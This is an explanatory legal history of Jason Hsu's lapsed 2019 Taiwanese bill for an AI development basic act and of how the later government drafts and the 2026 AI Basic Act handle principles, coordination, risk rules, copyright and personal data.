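# Jason Hsu's 2019 bill for an artificial intelligence basic act in Taiwan

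## What the bill was and what happened to it

Jason Hsu (許毓仁) and other members of the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, introduced the draft Artificial Intelligence Development Basic Act (人工智慧發展基本法草案) in May 2019. It had 21 signatures, including Hsu's, but never became law. Chang Chung-hsin (章忠信, 2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, an article on Taiwan's present AI statute and intellectual property, calls Hsu's bill the country's first legislative proposal on AI. Parliament passed the present statute, the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, on 23 December 2025, working from a cabinet bill and bills by members elected in 2024. The Act took effect on 14 January 2026.

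Hsu's bill was the first in Taiwan to cover AI as a whole, though parliament had already passed an act on experiments with self-driving vehicles at the end of 2018. Eddie Hsiung (熊全迪, 2024) counts that act as a law made in response to AI in *淺談當前人工智慧發展的若干重要法律議題及法制展望*, a survey for Taiwan's bar journal. Hsiung's list of proposals for a general AI law starts in 2019, as does the history in JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*.

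The bill is often called the "AI Basic Act" in English, but this omits the word 發展 ("development"), which is in the bill's Chinese title and not in the title of the law now in force. Translators also render 基本法 variously as "basic act", "basic law" and "fundamental act", so an English title doesn't reliably show which draft a writer means. The parliamentary number, 院總第1021號委員提案第23371號 ("Overall No. 1021, Member's Bill No. 23371"), is more reliable. The English format comes from *Sensitive Science and Technology Protection Bill* (2018), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, of another member's bill from the same parliament. That 2018 bill and an AI bill from 2022 also have the overall number 1021, so this number appears to mark a subject file. The second number identifies the individual bill.

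Hsu was a legislator for the Kuomintang (KMT), then the main opposition party, and held one of the 34 seats that parties fill from nationwide lists. Before entering parliament in February 2016, he had co-founded TEDxTaipei, which stages public talks. In parliament he specialized in technology law. He worked on the law that lets firms test new financial services under relaxed rules, and he promoted blockchain.

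### What a basic act can and cannot do

Parliament passes a basic act (基本法) in the same way as any other statute, but a basic act is addressed to the government. It sets principles and duties for the government in a policy field and leaves the detailed rules to other laws, which Taiwanese lawyers call 作用法, roughly "operative statutes". The wording of Article 4 of the 2026 Act is typical. The government "shall" follow a list of principles when it promotes AI research and use (Presidential Office, *人工智慧基本法*, 2026). A company that ignored those principles would not breach Article 4 and would break the law only if it also violated an operative statute, such as the copyright or personal data statutes.

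A regulatory statute with penalties, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, applies directly to companies. The EU act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans some, and imposes safety duties on firms, backed by large fines. Chang Chung-hsin therefore classes the EU and South Korean approaches as "hard law", and Taiwan's basic act as "soft law", along with the approaches of the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. A basic act is soft in the sense that it prescribes no punishment, but it is still a binding statute that the government has to obey.

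A basic act can still impose duties on ministries. The 2026 Act, for instance, gives them two years to bring their rules into line with it. But Chang points out that the executive can issue regulations only within the powers existing statutes give it, and where a new statute is necessary, it can only draft one and send it to parliament. A basic act also does not outrank other laws. Taiwan's general rule is that the more specific statute prevails in a conflict, and the rule makes no exception for basic acts.

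Chang's example is the National Central Library, which by law keeps graduate theses and lets the public read them on its premises. The 2026 Act generally favors new technology where laws conflict, but Chang thinks the library could not rely on this to copy those theses into a language model's training data against their authors' wishes. His main complaint about the Act is that it fails to spell out what rights people have when others develop and use AI, rather than that it lacks penalties. Without those rights, he argues, the Act is mostly declarations of policy with little effect.

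Lawyers in Taiwan have long debated whether AI needs a basic act or a dedicated statute (專法) with operative rules. Hsiung suggested in 2024 that readers should judge any draft not by its name but by whether it settles matters such as civil and criminal liability, legal personality for AI or special rules on personal data, or only announces principles. The bills that parliament had discussed since 2019 all only announced principles, according to PPC Land's 2025 trade-press article *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps*. If that is true of Hsu's bill, passing it would have put no direct obligations on private companies.

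### From introduction to lapse

A legislator who wants to introduce a bill needs at least fifteen co-signatories, a bar that Hsu's 21 names cleared. Party caucuses can introduce bills without collecting signatures, and the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, sends in its own. After that the stages are the same for all of them:

1. The Procedure Committee puts the bill on the agenda of the full chamber. At first reading an official reads out the title, and the chamber refers the bill to a committee. Members can also vote to skip the committee and go straight to second reading.
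2. The committee examines the text and reports back. It can hold public hearings, and it can leave disputed articles to negotiation between the party caucuses.
3. At second reading the full chamber debates the bill and decides on its articles.
4. At third reading members normally change only wording, unless they find a contradiction within the bill or with another law. They then vote on the whole.

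Bills are referred to a committee almost automatically, but the committee's conveners choose which ones to schedule for review, and many members' bills are left waiting. A review can also leave much of a bill undecided. When two committees finished their joint first review of the later AI bills in August 2025, they had agreed on the title and three provisions and left most of the rest to the caucuses.

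Hsu's bill dated from May 2019, which left only the end of one regular session and one more regular session before the general election of 11 January 2020. Under the constitution, the Legislative Yuan has two regular sessions a year, from February to the end of May and from September to the end of December, with extensions where necessary.

The main legal accounts mention no committee review of the bill. Chang Chung-hsin goes straight from its introduction in May 2019 to a bill by the Taiwan People's Party, a smaller opposition party, in September 2022. The first committee event he mentions is a public hearing that December on teaching students about fraud and money laundering, which also covered AI, virtual currency and the metaverse. Hsiung lists the 2019 bill but mentions no review either. This is weak evidence that no review took place, because neither lawyer set out to follow the bill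 through parliament, and a committee could have put it on an agenda without making progress on it. Still, the lack of any mention is consistent with the bill having stopped at or soon after referral.

Hsu's bill had not passed when the parliamentary term ended on 31 January 2020. Under Article 13 of the Law Governing the Legislative Yuan's Power (立法院職權行使法), a new parliament does not continue with bills that the old one left undecided, except for budgets, final accounts and citizens' petitions. If Hsu's bill was still pending that day, it lapsed without being voted down. Anyone who wanted to revive it had to write a new bill, gather new signatures and start again at first reading.

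Hsu could not reintroduce the bill himself because his seat expired with the term and he did not return to parliament in the elections of 2020 or 2024. Other legislators reused its title, 人工智慧發展基本法, for further bills that Hsiung records in 2020 and March 2024. If the 2020 bill was introduced in the new parliament, it would have faced the same end-of-term deadline four years later.

Neither Chang Chung-hsin nor Hsiung explains why the 2019 bill failed. Chang Li-ching (2024) writes in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Development on Taiwan's Legal System and Legislation* that few people in Taiwan knew much about AI before generative models arrived, and that the debate on regulating it was mostly about ethical codes and other soft law. She does not connect this to Hsu's bill. Her survey of AI law before 2022 covers the two acts on experiments in finance and self-driving vehicles, the science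 ministry's research guidelines and the rules on medical devices, but not the bill.

### Two mistaken attributions

The bill is obscure, and it may since have been credited to the wrong party. At the committee meeting of August 2025, the KMT legislator Ko Chih-en (柯志恩) attacked the cabinet for still having no AI bill of its own. According to the Taipei Times, she said that the administration of President Tsai Ing-wen, of the Democratic Progressive Party, had unveiled a draft of the act in 2019. The draft law of that year was Hsu's, and he belonged to Ko's own party, the KMT. Ko may instead have been thinking of the AI Technology R&D Guidelines, which the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in September 2019. Those are voluntary ethical guidelines for researchers, not a bill.

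The cabinet began planning an AI act in 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, and the National Science and Technology Council published a draft on 15 July of that year. The ministry's starting date is probably about a year too late. Hsiung's *Taiwan Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites press reports from May and June 2023 that a cabinet version was already in preparation. Chang Li-ching adds that in July 2023 the Council promised a draft for that September, and that the cabinet postponed it in early August. Even if the cabinet began work in 2023, that was four years after Hsu introduced his bill.

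The other mix-up comes from English-language legal guides and concerns a private body, the International Artificial Intelligence and Law Research Foundation. In a chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2022 Comparisons* dated 31 May 2022, the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li described a "draft Basic Act for Developments of Artificial Intelligence" that had come from parliament and was still under review there. Hsu's bill had lapsed more than two years before, so the firm was most likely describing the 2020 bill of the same name. The 2023 edition kept the English title but attributed "the aforementioned draft" to the foundation and added that parliament had not reviewed it. A reader comparing the two editions would reasonably conclude that the foundation had written the bill that was before parliament in 2022.

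Hsu's 2019 bill cannot have been the foundation's draft, which came later. Chang Li-ching, the foundation's chief executive, led the drafting and says that work began in August 2022 and that the foundation released its text on 25 March 2023. The Chinese titles also differ. The foundation's draft is called 人工智慧基本法草案, without the word "development", although Hsiung and JD Supra both include that word in their English versions of the title. A foundation also cannot introduce a bill and can only persuade legislators to do so, which was one of the draft's stated aims. In March 2024, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that KMT legislators had presented an AI basic act at a joint news conference with the foundation.

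The foundation's draft can also be mistaken for the cabinet's. Its explanatory statement, which a law journal printed in September 2023 as *人工智慧基本法草案總說明及草案條文* (2023), is written as if by the cabinet and refers to "this Yuan" (本院) approving the Taiwan AI Action Plan in 2018. Chang Li-ching's English account of the draft accordingly attributes the foundation's 24-article AI Basic Act to "the government" in one sentence. The cabinet had not yet released a draft when she published that account.

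## The bill's principles, ethics provisions and government coordination

The legal histories that mention Hsu's bill give its title, date and sponsors, but not the content of its articles or Hsu's reasons for proposing it. They therefore do not show how the bill defined AI, what principles it contained, who would have had to follow any ethics provisions or whether it set up a coordinating body. The text should be on file at the Legislative Yuan under No. 23371.

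PPC Land comes closest to describing the bill, but its remark is about the AI bills since 2019 in general and does not single out Hsu's. In the 2022 Chambers guide, Lee and Li described a draft that would set "fundamental principles" for AI development and for the government's promotion of the technology. But that was probably the 2020 bill, whose sponsors may have changed Hsu's wording. The wording of the March 2024 bill may also differ from Hsu's.

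### The research guidelines of September 2019

Lawyers have described the AI Technology R&D Guidelines in much more detail. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued them four months after Hsu introduced his bill. *Taiwan science ministry and universities launch AI development guidelines* (Strong, 2019) reported on 25 September that four universities had worked with the ministry on the launch. Legislators were more concerned about the workforce and wondered whether the ministry had done enough to prepare for an expected 100,000 AI jobs over the next five years.

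Hsiung summarizes the guidelines' three core values:

- **Human-centred values:** AI research should improve human life and help build a society that respects dignity, freedom and basic rights.
- **Sustainable development:** Researchers should balance economic growth, social progress and protection of the environment.
- **Diversity and inclusion:** Researchers should make room for people with different values and backgrounds, start discussions across disciplines and help the public understand AI.

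The ministry derived eight principles from these values. AI should serve the common good, treat people fairly, leave humans in control and be safe. Developers should protect privacy and manage data properly, make their systems transparent and traceable, and be able to explain the results. They should also be accountable for their work and communicate with the people it affects.

According to the 2022 Chambers guide, the principle of transparency and traceability requires developers to ensure that the public can learn what goes into an AI system's decisions, including by disclosing information about its components, parameters and calculations. Developers must also record how they collected and labelled data and which algorithms they used, so that people affected by a decision can later seek an explanation or a remedy.

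These instructions had no legal force, despite the word "must". Lee and Li noted in the same guide that Taiwan had no law or regulation specifically on AI transparency. Hsiung also summarizes the guidelines in milder terms, writing that researchers should do what they can to observe the core values.

### What guidance and a statute can each do

A ministry can issue guidelines without a vote in parliament and revise them as the technology changes. It can also write them for researchers directly, whereas a basic act is addressed to the government. Guidelines therefore suit advice on matters such as data labelling, which researchers deal with long before anyone uses the finished system. But a researcher who ignores voluntary guidelines breaks no law, and the ministry can withdraw them.

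A statute stays in force until parliament changes it, and it can bind ministries that had no part in writing it. Wang Chi-hsuan argues in *Legislation of Ethical Norms for Artificial Intelligence* that putting ethical principles in a basic act would also establish the basic values of a society that uses AI, and that these values could then guide related laws. Wang was comparing the foundation's draft with the 2024 government draft, but his argument would apply to any basic act with an ethics article.

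The Judicial Reform Foundation, a civil society group with legal expertise, responded to the 2024 draft in *Opinions on the National Science and Technology Council's "Artificial Intelligence Basic Act"*. It argues that people's rights are fully protected only when the law recognizes them and the system for enforcing them is workable and accountable. A list of principles could serve Wang's purpose by giving ministries values to follow when they draft other laws, but still fall short of this standard, because a person harmed by an AI system might have no new claim to bring.

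### The case of a biased scoring system

Suppose that in 2020 a city government used software to score applications for housing aid, and flawed training data caused the software to give disabled applicants lower scores. Under the guidelines, the software's developers should have avoided such discrimination and kept records that would help trace it. A rejected applicant could have cited the guidelines in a complaint, but they gave her no legal right to see those records or have her application rescored. They were also written for researchers, not for the city office that relied on the scores.

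Her better option would have been ordinary administrative law. Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids agencies to treat people differently without a legitimate reason, whether or not an official used software. It would have been hard to prove that the software caused the difference in treatment, especially if nobody had kept the records. She would also have had no precedent to rely on. As late as May 2022, Lee and Li reported in the Chambers guide that no Taiwanese court had ruled on discrimination by algorithms and that no law dealt with it specifically.

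If Hsu's bill contained only a general principle of fairness, the applicant could have cited that principle in her appeal, but she would not have gained a separate right to an explanation, a correction or compensation. Those rights would have required an express provision in the bill or a later statute creating them.

Job applicants had more specific protection under Article 5 of the Employment Service Act, which bars employers from discriminating on grounds including race, age, disability, horoscope and blood type. The article does not mention AI, but Lee and Li discuss it as a limit on recruitment software, so an employer could break it by using a biased program.

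In 2019, the year of Hsu's bill, the Railway Bureau tested a video surveillance system with facial recognition, which was meant to alert station staff or police to unusual situations. The trial immediately raised objections about privacy and legality, and the bureau later expressed reluctance to use facial recognition in future, according to the 2023 Chambers edition. Lee and Li had found no court decision on government use of AI by then.

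The cabinet did not issue guidelines on generative AI for its own agencies until August 2023. According to Hsiung, their ten points include requirements that officials make the final judgment themselves and not use unverified AI output as the only basis for a decision. Agencies should also disclose their use of generative AI where appropriate. These rules are closer to the housing example because they apply to the officials who make decisions, but they cover systems that generate text or images, so they may not apply to a scoring program.

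### Coordination between ministries

When Hsu introduced his bill, Taiwan divided responsibility for AI by industry. The Ministry of Economic Affairs oversaw experiments with self-driving vehicles, the Financial Supervisory Commission oversaw financial technology experiments, and the health ministry and its food and drug agency dealt with medical products. No regulator had a leading role in monitoring AI or enforcing rules on it, and this was still true in May 2022. According to Lee and Li in the Chambers guide, this is because AI has uses in many industries, so each authority deals with it in its own field.

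This arrangement could produce detailed rules where a regulator took an interest. Since June 2017, for example, investment advisers that offer automated advice have had to supervise the algorithms behind it. But Hsiung points out that these rules were, strictly speaking, self-regulation. An industry association wrote them and the Financial Supervisory Commission approved them, so they were neither a statute nor a government regulation.

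The cabinet's common program was the Taiwan AI Action Plan of 2018, which had five themes: training AI specialists, promoting lead projects, making Taiwan an international center for AI innovation, opening up regulations and test sites, and bringing AI into industry. Under the plan, the government was also to consider whether it needed new rules on subjects such as employment, legal personality for AI, works created by AI, consumer protection, open data and public procurement. The 2023 Chambers edition still described this review as unfinished.

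A basic act could have set a legal deadline for the review and put one body in charge of it, but it is unclear from accounts of Hsu's bill whether it would have done either. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, set up in August 2022, took on part of the work through its Administration for Digital Industries, which was responsible for providing guidance and incentives for innovation in AI and other digital industries. Existing regulators kept their enforcement powers.

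## How the later government drafts and the 2026 law compare

Taiwan passed an AI basic act almost six years after Hsu's bill lapsed. In the meantime a political party, a private foundation, two government bodies and several groups of legislators wrote their own versions. The main steps were:

- 2020: A member's bill reused Hsu's title.
- September 2022: The Taiwan People's Party (TPP) caucus introduced an AI Development Act (人工智慧發展法), No. 28966. Chang Chung-hsin mentions no TPP bill from 2023, but he quotes one from the papers for the first sitting of the autumn 2024 session.
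- March 2023: The International Artificial Intelligence and Law Research Foundation released its private draft.
- 15 July 2024: The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) published the 2024 draft. It sent a version to the cabinet on 22 October.
- 26 February 2025: The cabinet transferred the drafting to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), which already handled AI risk management and data governance.
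- Spring and summer 2025: Parliament held hearings and reviewed a series of members' bills.
- 28 August 2025: The cabinet sent its own bill to parliament.
- 23 December 2025: Parliament passed the Act.

Unlike the government texts, the foundation's draft placed duties on companies. Developers and providers would have had to file and publish technical documents before releasing an AI system (Article 17). A high-risk system would also have needed a safety monitoring plan approved by a ministry, and its provider would have had to submit regular safety reports after release (Article 18). Article 19 would have required immediate notice of serious harm. The 2026 Act contains none of these duties.

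### The three government texts

*New Development* (2025), by the international law firm K&L Gates, describes the cabinet's version as a slight revision of the 2024 draft. Parliament then made larger changes, mainly to the provisions on who is in charge and on conflicts with other laws. The 2024 draft had 18 articles, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024), and the 2026 Act has 20.

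| | 2024 draft | 2025 cabinet bill | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Art. 2: autonomous, machine-based systems | No change that K&L Gates reports | Art. 3: nearly the same, without "machine-based" |
| Principles | Art. 3: seven | No change that K&L Gates reports | Art. 4: the same seven |
| Competent authority | None | None, but MODA coordinates rule-making | Art. 2: NSTC and local governments |
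| Coordinating body | Left open | Existing cross-ministry meetings | Art. 6: committee under the premier |
| Risk classification | Art. 10: ministries may set standards | MODA must act against harmful uses | Art. 16: ministries must set rules as needed |
| Conflict with other laws | Art. 5: other laws should not hinder new technology | Lacked the Act's clause, according to Chang | Art. 11: new technology has priority, within the seven principles |

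Hsu's 2019 bill is not in the table because the published accounts do not describe its articles.

The definition of artificial intelligence changed little between 2024 and 2026. In *NSTC announced the draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, Tseng and Huang place it in Article 2 of the draft. It covers systems that can operate autonomously and use machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024), K&L Gates found it mostly in line with definitions in the European Union, the United States and the OECD. The Judicial Reform Foundation objected that the draft did not define terms used in the definition, such as "machine learning" and "algorithm", and the Act does not define them either.

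The difference in wording could matter for older kinds of software. The foundation's draft expressly covered machine learning, statistical methods, and systems that reason from a stored body of knowledge. The Act's phrase "machine learning and algorithms" might leave out a program that scores applications for housing aid with a fixed formula, even though such a program can also discriminate.

The seven principles are sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. According to K&L Gates, the NSTC drew on foreign and international documents for each one. For example, the human autonomy principle refers to an OECD recommendation, the transparency principle to the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, and the accountability principle to a Singaporean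 framework for generative AI. Wang found that the principles in the NSTC's and the foundation's drafts differed little from those of major countries.

Wan Mei-ling (萬美玲) and other legislators tried to add the protection of intellectual property as a further principle. A later motion led by fellow legislator Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞) included the idea, but parliament left it out of the law. Chang takes this as a sign that legislators worried about holding back AI. He still thinks several of the seven principles protect intellectual property indirectly. Accountability, for instance, would mean that developers who profit from other people's works should obtain licenses.

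None of the main accounts of the drafting credits Hsu's 2019 bill with any part of the Act. Similar wording alone would not show a connection, because Taiwanese drafters often copy from older statutes. For example, Article 18 of the Act, which orders ministries to bring their rules into line with it, closely resembles Article 23 of the foundation's draft. But according to the foundation's notes, its version follows Article 16 of the Ocean Basic Act, so the Act's drafters could have copied the same source. Chang does trace incentives in Article 10 of the Act to a TPP proposal, and Article 11 to bills from two groups of legislators elected in 2024.

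### The dispute over coordination

The 2024 draft named no competent authority, the body responsible for carrying out a Taiwanese statute. Article 17 only required ministries to consult the central science authority on how to apply the act where existing rules had gaps. The Judicial Reform Foundation complained that this left nobody responsible for monitoring progress.

The cabinet bill did not name an authority either. Chang explains that this was usual for a basic act. According to K&L Gates, the cabinet ruled out a new agency and wanted MODA to work out the detailed rules with other ministries.

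Legislators insisted that the law name a central authority, and Chang lists six of their bills that supported this. They chose the NSTC, ten months after the cabinet had taken the drafting away from it. As a result, the Act divides the work. The NSTC is the central authority, MODA prepares the risk framework, and each ministry deals with AI in its own field. Copyright questions, for example, still go to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and its intellectual property office.

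Bills led by Ko Ju-chun and Hsu Yu-chen (許宇甄, not Jason Hsu) also called for a National AI Strategy Special Committee. The cabinet had reservations because it already had a cross-ministry meeting on digital policy and law. It had set this up in April 2023, according to *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議 卓榮泰：積極建構「主權AI」* (SETN 三立新聞網, 2026). Three ministers without portfolio co-chaired it, and four groups dealt with AI law, personal data, data innovation and digital services. They met whenever a subject required it. In a written report for a joint committee meeting on 14 May 2025, the cabinet said that the cross-ministry meeting, another existing mechanism or a task force could handle a sudden or major AI event.

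The cabinet had a reasonable case, since the existing meeting was already doing practical work. Chang says it tracked ministries' progress on the risk framework and on bills covering data sharing and health insurance data. But the cabinet had created the meeting and could presumably have stopped convening it. A committee required by statute is harder to abandon, and the statute can guarantee outsiders seats on it.

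Parliament sided with the legislators. Under Article 6 of the Act, the premier convenes the committee. Its members are:

- scholars and other experts
- representatives of civil society groups concerned with AI and of industry
- ministers without portfolio
- the heads or representatives of relevant agencies
- mayors and county magistrates.

The committee coordinates, promotes and supervises AI policy nationwide and adopts the national AI development guidelines. It must meet at least once a year and hold an extra meeting in an emergency or major incident. The NSTC handles its staff work.

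The cabinet announced on 21 May 2026 that it would set up the committee and that the NSTC would lead work on the guidelines, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). Premier Cho Jung-tai chaired the first meeting on 23 June. The meeting settled on a vision of "sovereign AI" built on local data and democratic values, with education, medicine, finance and justice as demonstration fields, according to the Central News Agency's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (中央社, 2026). Two members, Taipei mayor Chiang Wan-an and Taichung mayor Lu Shiow-yen, were absent, according to Chen Wei-jui's *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席* (陳威叡, 2026).

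The committee had therefore met at least once by December 2026, which satisfies the Act's minimum for the year. The press does not seem to have reported a second meeting. A large body that meets so rarely can approve a strategy, but ministries will probably have to settle most disputes elsewhere. Chang expects the committee to replace only some functions of the older cross-ministry meeting.

### Risk classification and deadlines

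Under Article 10 of the 2024 draft, MODA was to promote a framework for classifying AI risks consistent with international practice. The draft said that ministries "may" then set standards for the industries they supervise, and the Judicial Reform Foundation pointed out that this wording allowed a ministry to decline. The Foundation also noted that the draft set no deadline for reviewing existing laws, whereas the basic acts on communications and the ocean each allowed two years and the one on Indigenous peoples allowed three.

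The Act is firmer on both points. Under Article 16, ministries "shall" draw up risk-based rules, but only as needed to manage AI risks in their fields. Article 18 sets the two-year deadline for revising existing rules. Article 16 also requires restrictions or bans, in accordance with the law, on uses that cause the harms listed in Article 5, which include injury to people or property, threats to national security and unlawful discrimination. The Act does not ban any specific technology, whereas the European Union bans some uses of facial recognition.

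Article 5 requires clear precautions or warnings on any product that a ministry, after consulting MODA, finds to be a high-risk application. This is probably the closest the Act comes to placing a direct requirement on companies. Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk uses and to create remedies, compensation or insurance.

Research is exempt from Article 17 until someone puts it to use. In 2024 the Judicial Reform Foundation feared that companies would escape responsibility by claiming that a product was still in testing. K&L Gates reported that the cabinet bill narrowed the exemption, and the Act keeps the change. The exemption no longer covers developers who test a system in a real environment or use research results in a product or service.

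Article 19 of the Act also requires government offices that use AI to assess the risks and adopt rules or internal controls. If a city used software to score applications for housing aid, however, a rejected applicant would have no right under the Act to see the risk assessment or obtain an explanation of her score. The Judicial Reform Foundation's *Is Anyone There?*, written while the parties were negotiating the bill, called for a right to an explanation, a right to opt out of automated decisions, effective remedies and clear bans on certain uses. Ministries may create such rights in later laws, but the Act doesn't oblige them to.

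Much of the work was still under way in 2026. Cho told agencies to finish assessing the risks of their own AI use by July and to set up internal controls within a year, according to Focus Taiwan. Ministries have until January 2028 to write rules and industry guidelines. MODA's *第24次主管會議紀錄* (數位發展部, 2026) records that its risk framework was awaiting cabinet approval on 21 May, and that the ministry's leaders told staff that day to speed it up and aim for approval by the end of the month.

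In September the NSTC's deputy head, Su Chen-kang (蘇振綱), said that the government would use the two years after the Act's passage to build its systems for risk management and data governance (Hsieh Li-hui 謝莉慧, 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*). It was therefore too early at the end of 2026 to judge whether the change from "may" to "shall" had made much difference.

### AI training, copyright and personal data

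Under Article 5 of the 2024 draft, other laws should not be interpreted or applied in ways that hinder new technology. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights, in *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, warned that this could place the act above the Personal Data Protection Act and rules on finance and medical devices. Those laws were the existing safeguards for AI systems and their data. The association wanted the government to review the relevant laws and clarify how they fitted together.

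Neither Chang nor K&L Gates records a direct government reply. The association had a related fear that the privacy principle, which encourages the reuse of "non-sensitive" data, would open up personal data outside categories such as medical and genetic records. The cabinet addressed this in the notes to its bill, which, according to Chang, explain "non-sensitive" as neither personal nor confidential. This reading is much narrower than the one the association feared, but it does not appear in the text of the Act.

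Chang attributes Article 11, which contains the Act's conflict clause, to the bills led by Ko Ju-chun and Hsu Yu-chen. The clause did not come from the cabinet bill. Ko's version would have given new technologies and services priority over conflicting rules. It also included a sentence that the state should amend other laws if necessary, which parliament dropped. The final text requires the government to provide "reasonable use" (合理使用), support and subsidies for developing, training and testing AI. When laws conflict, their interpretation should favor new technologies and services if the result is consistent with the seven principles.

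In a June 2023 letter, Taiwan's intellectual property office stated that training a model on large numbers of works involves copying them and requires the owners' permission. A company that copies thousands of novels without permission to train a language model might now cite Article 11 in its defense, especially since the article's term 合理使用 is also the term for fair use in Taiwanese copyright law.

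Chang doubts that this would work. Article 11 applies to the government, but the executive has no power to grant fair use. Parliament writes specific exceptions into the Copyright Act, and courts decide other cases by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Article 11 also does not specify which conflicting laws it covers. Chang therefore argues that the more specific statute should prevail, and he considers copyright law more specific than a basic act on AI. Article 13 supports his view because it requires the government to ensure that training and its results uphold intellectual property rights.

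Article 11 does not mention copyright, and lawmakers would be unlikely to remove authors' rights without saying so. This weakens the reply the company could make, that Article 11 is the more specific rule because it is about AI training, while copyright law covers every kind of copying. The clause is more likely to matter in a close case, where a judge could cite it as a reason to read the fair use test generously.

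The company's position would be even harder if personal data were involved. Suppose a government agency wants to train a diabetes model on health insurance records, a use similar to a project with Google that the Taiwan Association for Human Rights questioned in 2024. Article 11 applies only if the result respects the seven principles, one of which expressly requires protecting privacy and using as little data as possible. Article 14 also requires ministries to work with the data protection authority to avoid unnecessary collection and build privacy into AI systems from the start. It would be hard for an agency to use the clause to escape the Personal Data Protection Act without ignoring these conditions, though the association was right that the 2024 wording encouraged agencies to try.

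A later statute could change the legal position more than Article 11 does. Chang points to a data innovation bill that the cabinet was considering. It defines government data to include material that agencies have obtained from others, which could include copyrighted works. He warns that agencies might infringe the owners' rights if they released such works on the basis of Article 11.

In June 2026 the government was still working on that legislation, on copyright guidelines for generative AI and on license terms for "sovereign AI" training data. *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家 詹方冠解析AI新十大建設推動策略* (Wang Yi-ping 王苡蘋, 2026) reports a speech in which Chan Fang-kuan (詹方冠), deputy head of the National Development Council, listed all three. The work on license terms suggests that officials, like Chang, expect AI developers will still need permission for at least some of the material they use.
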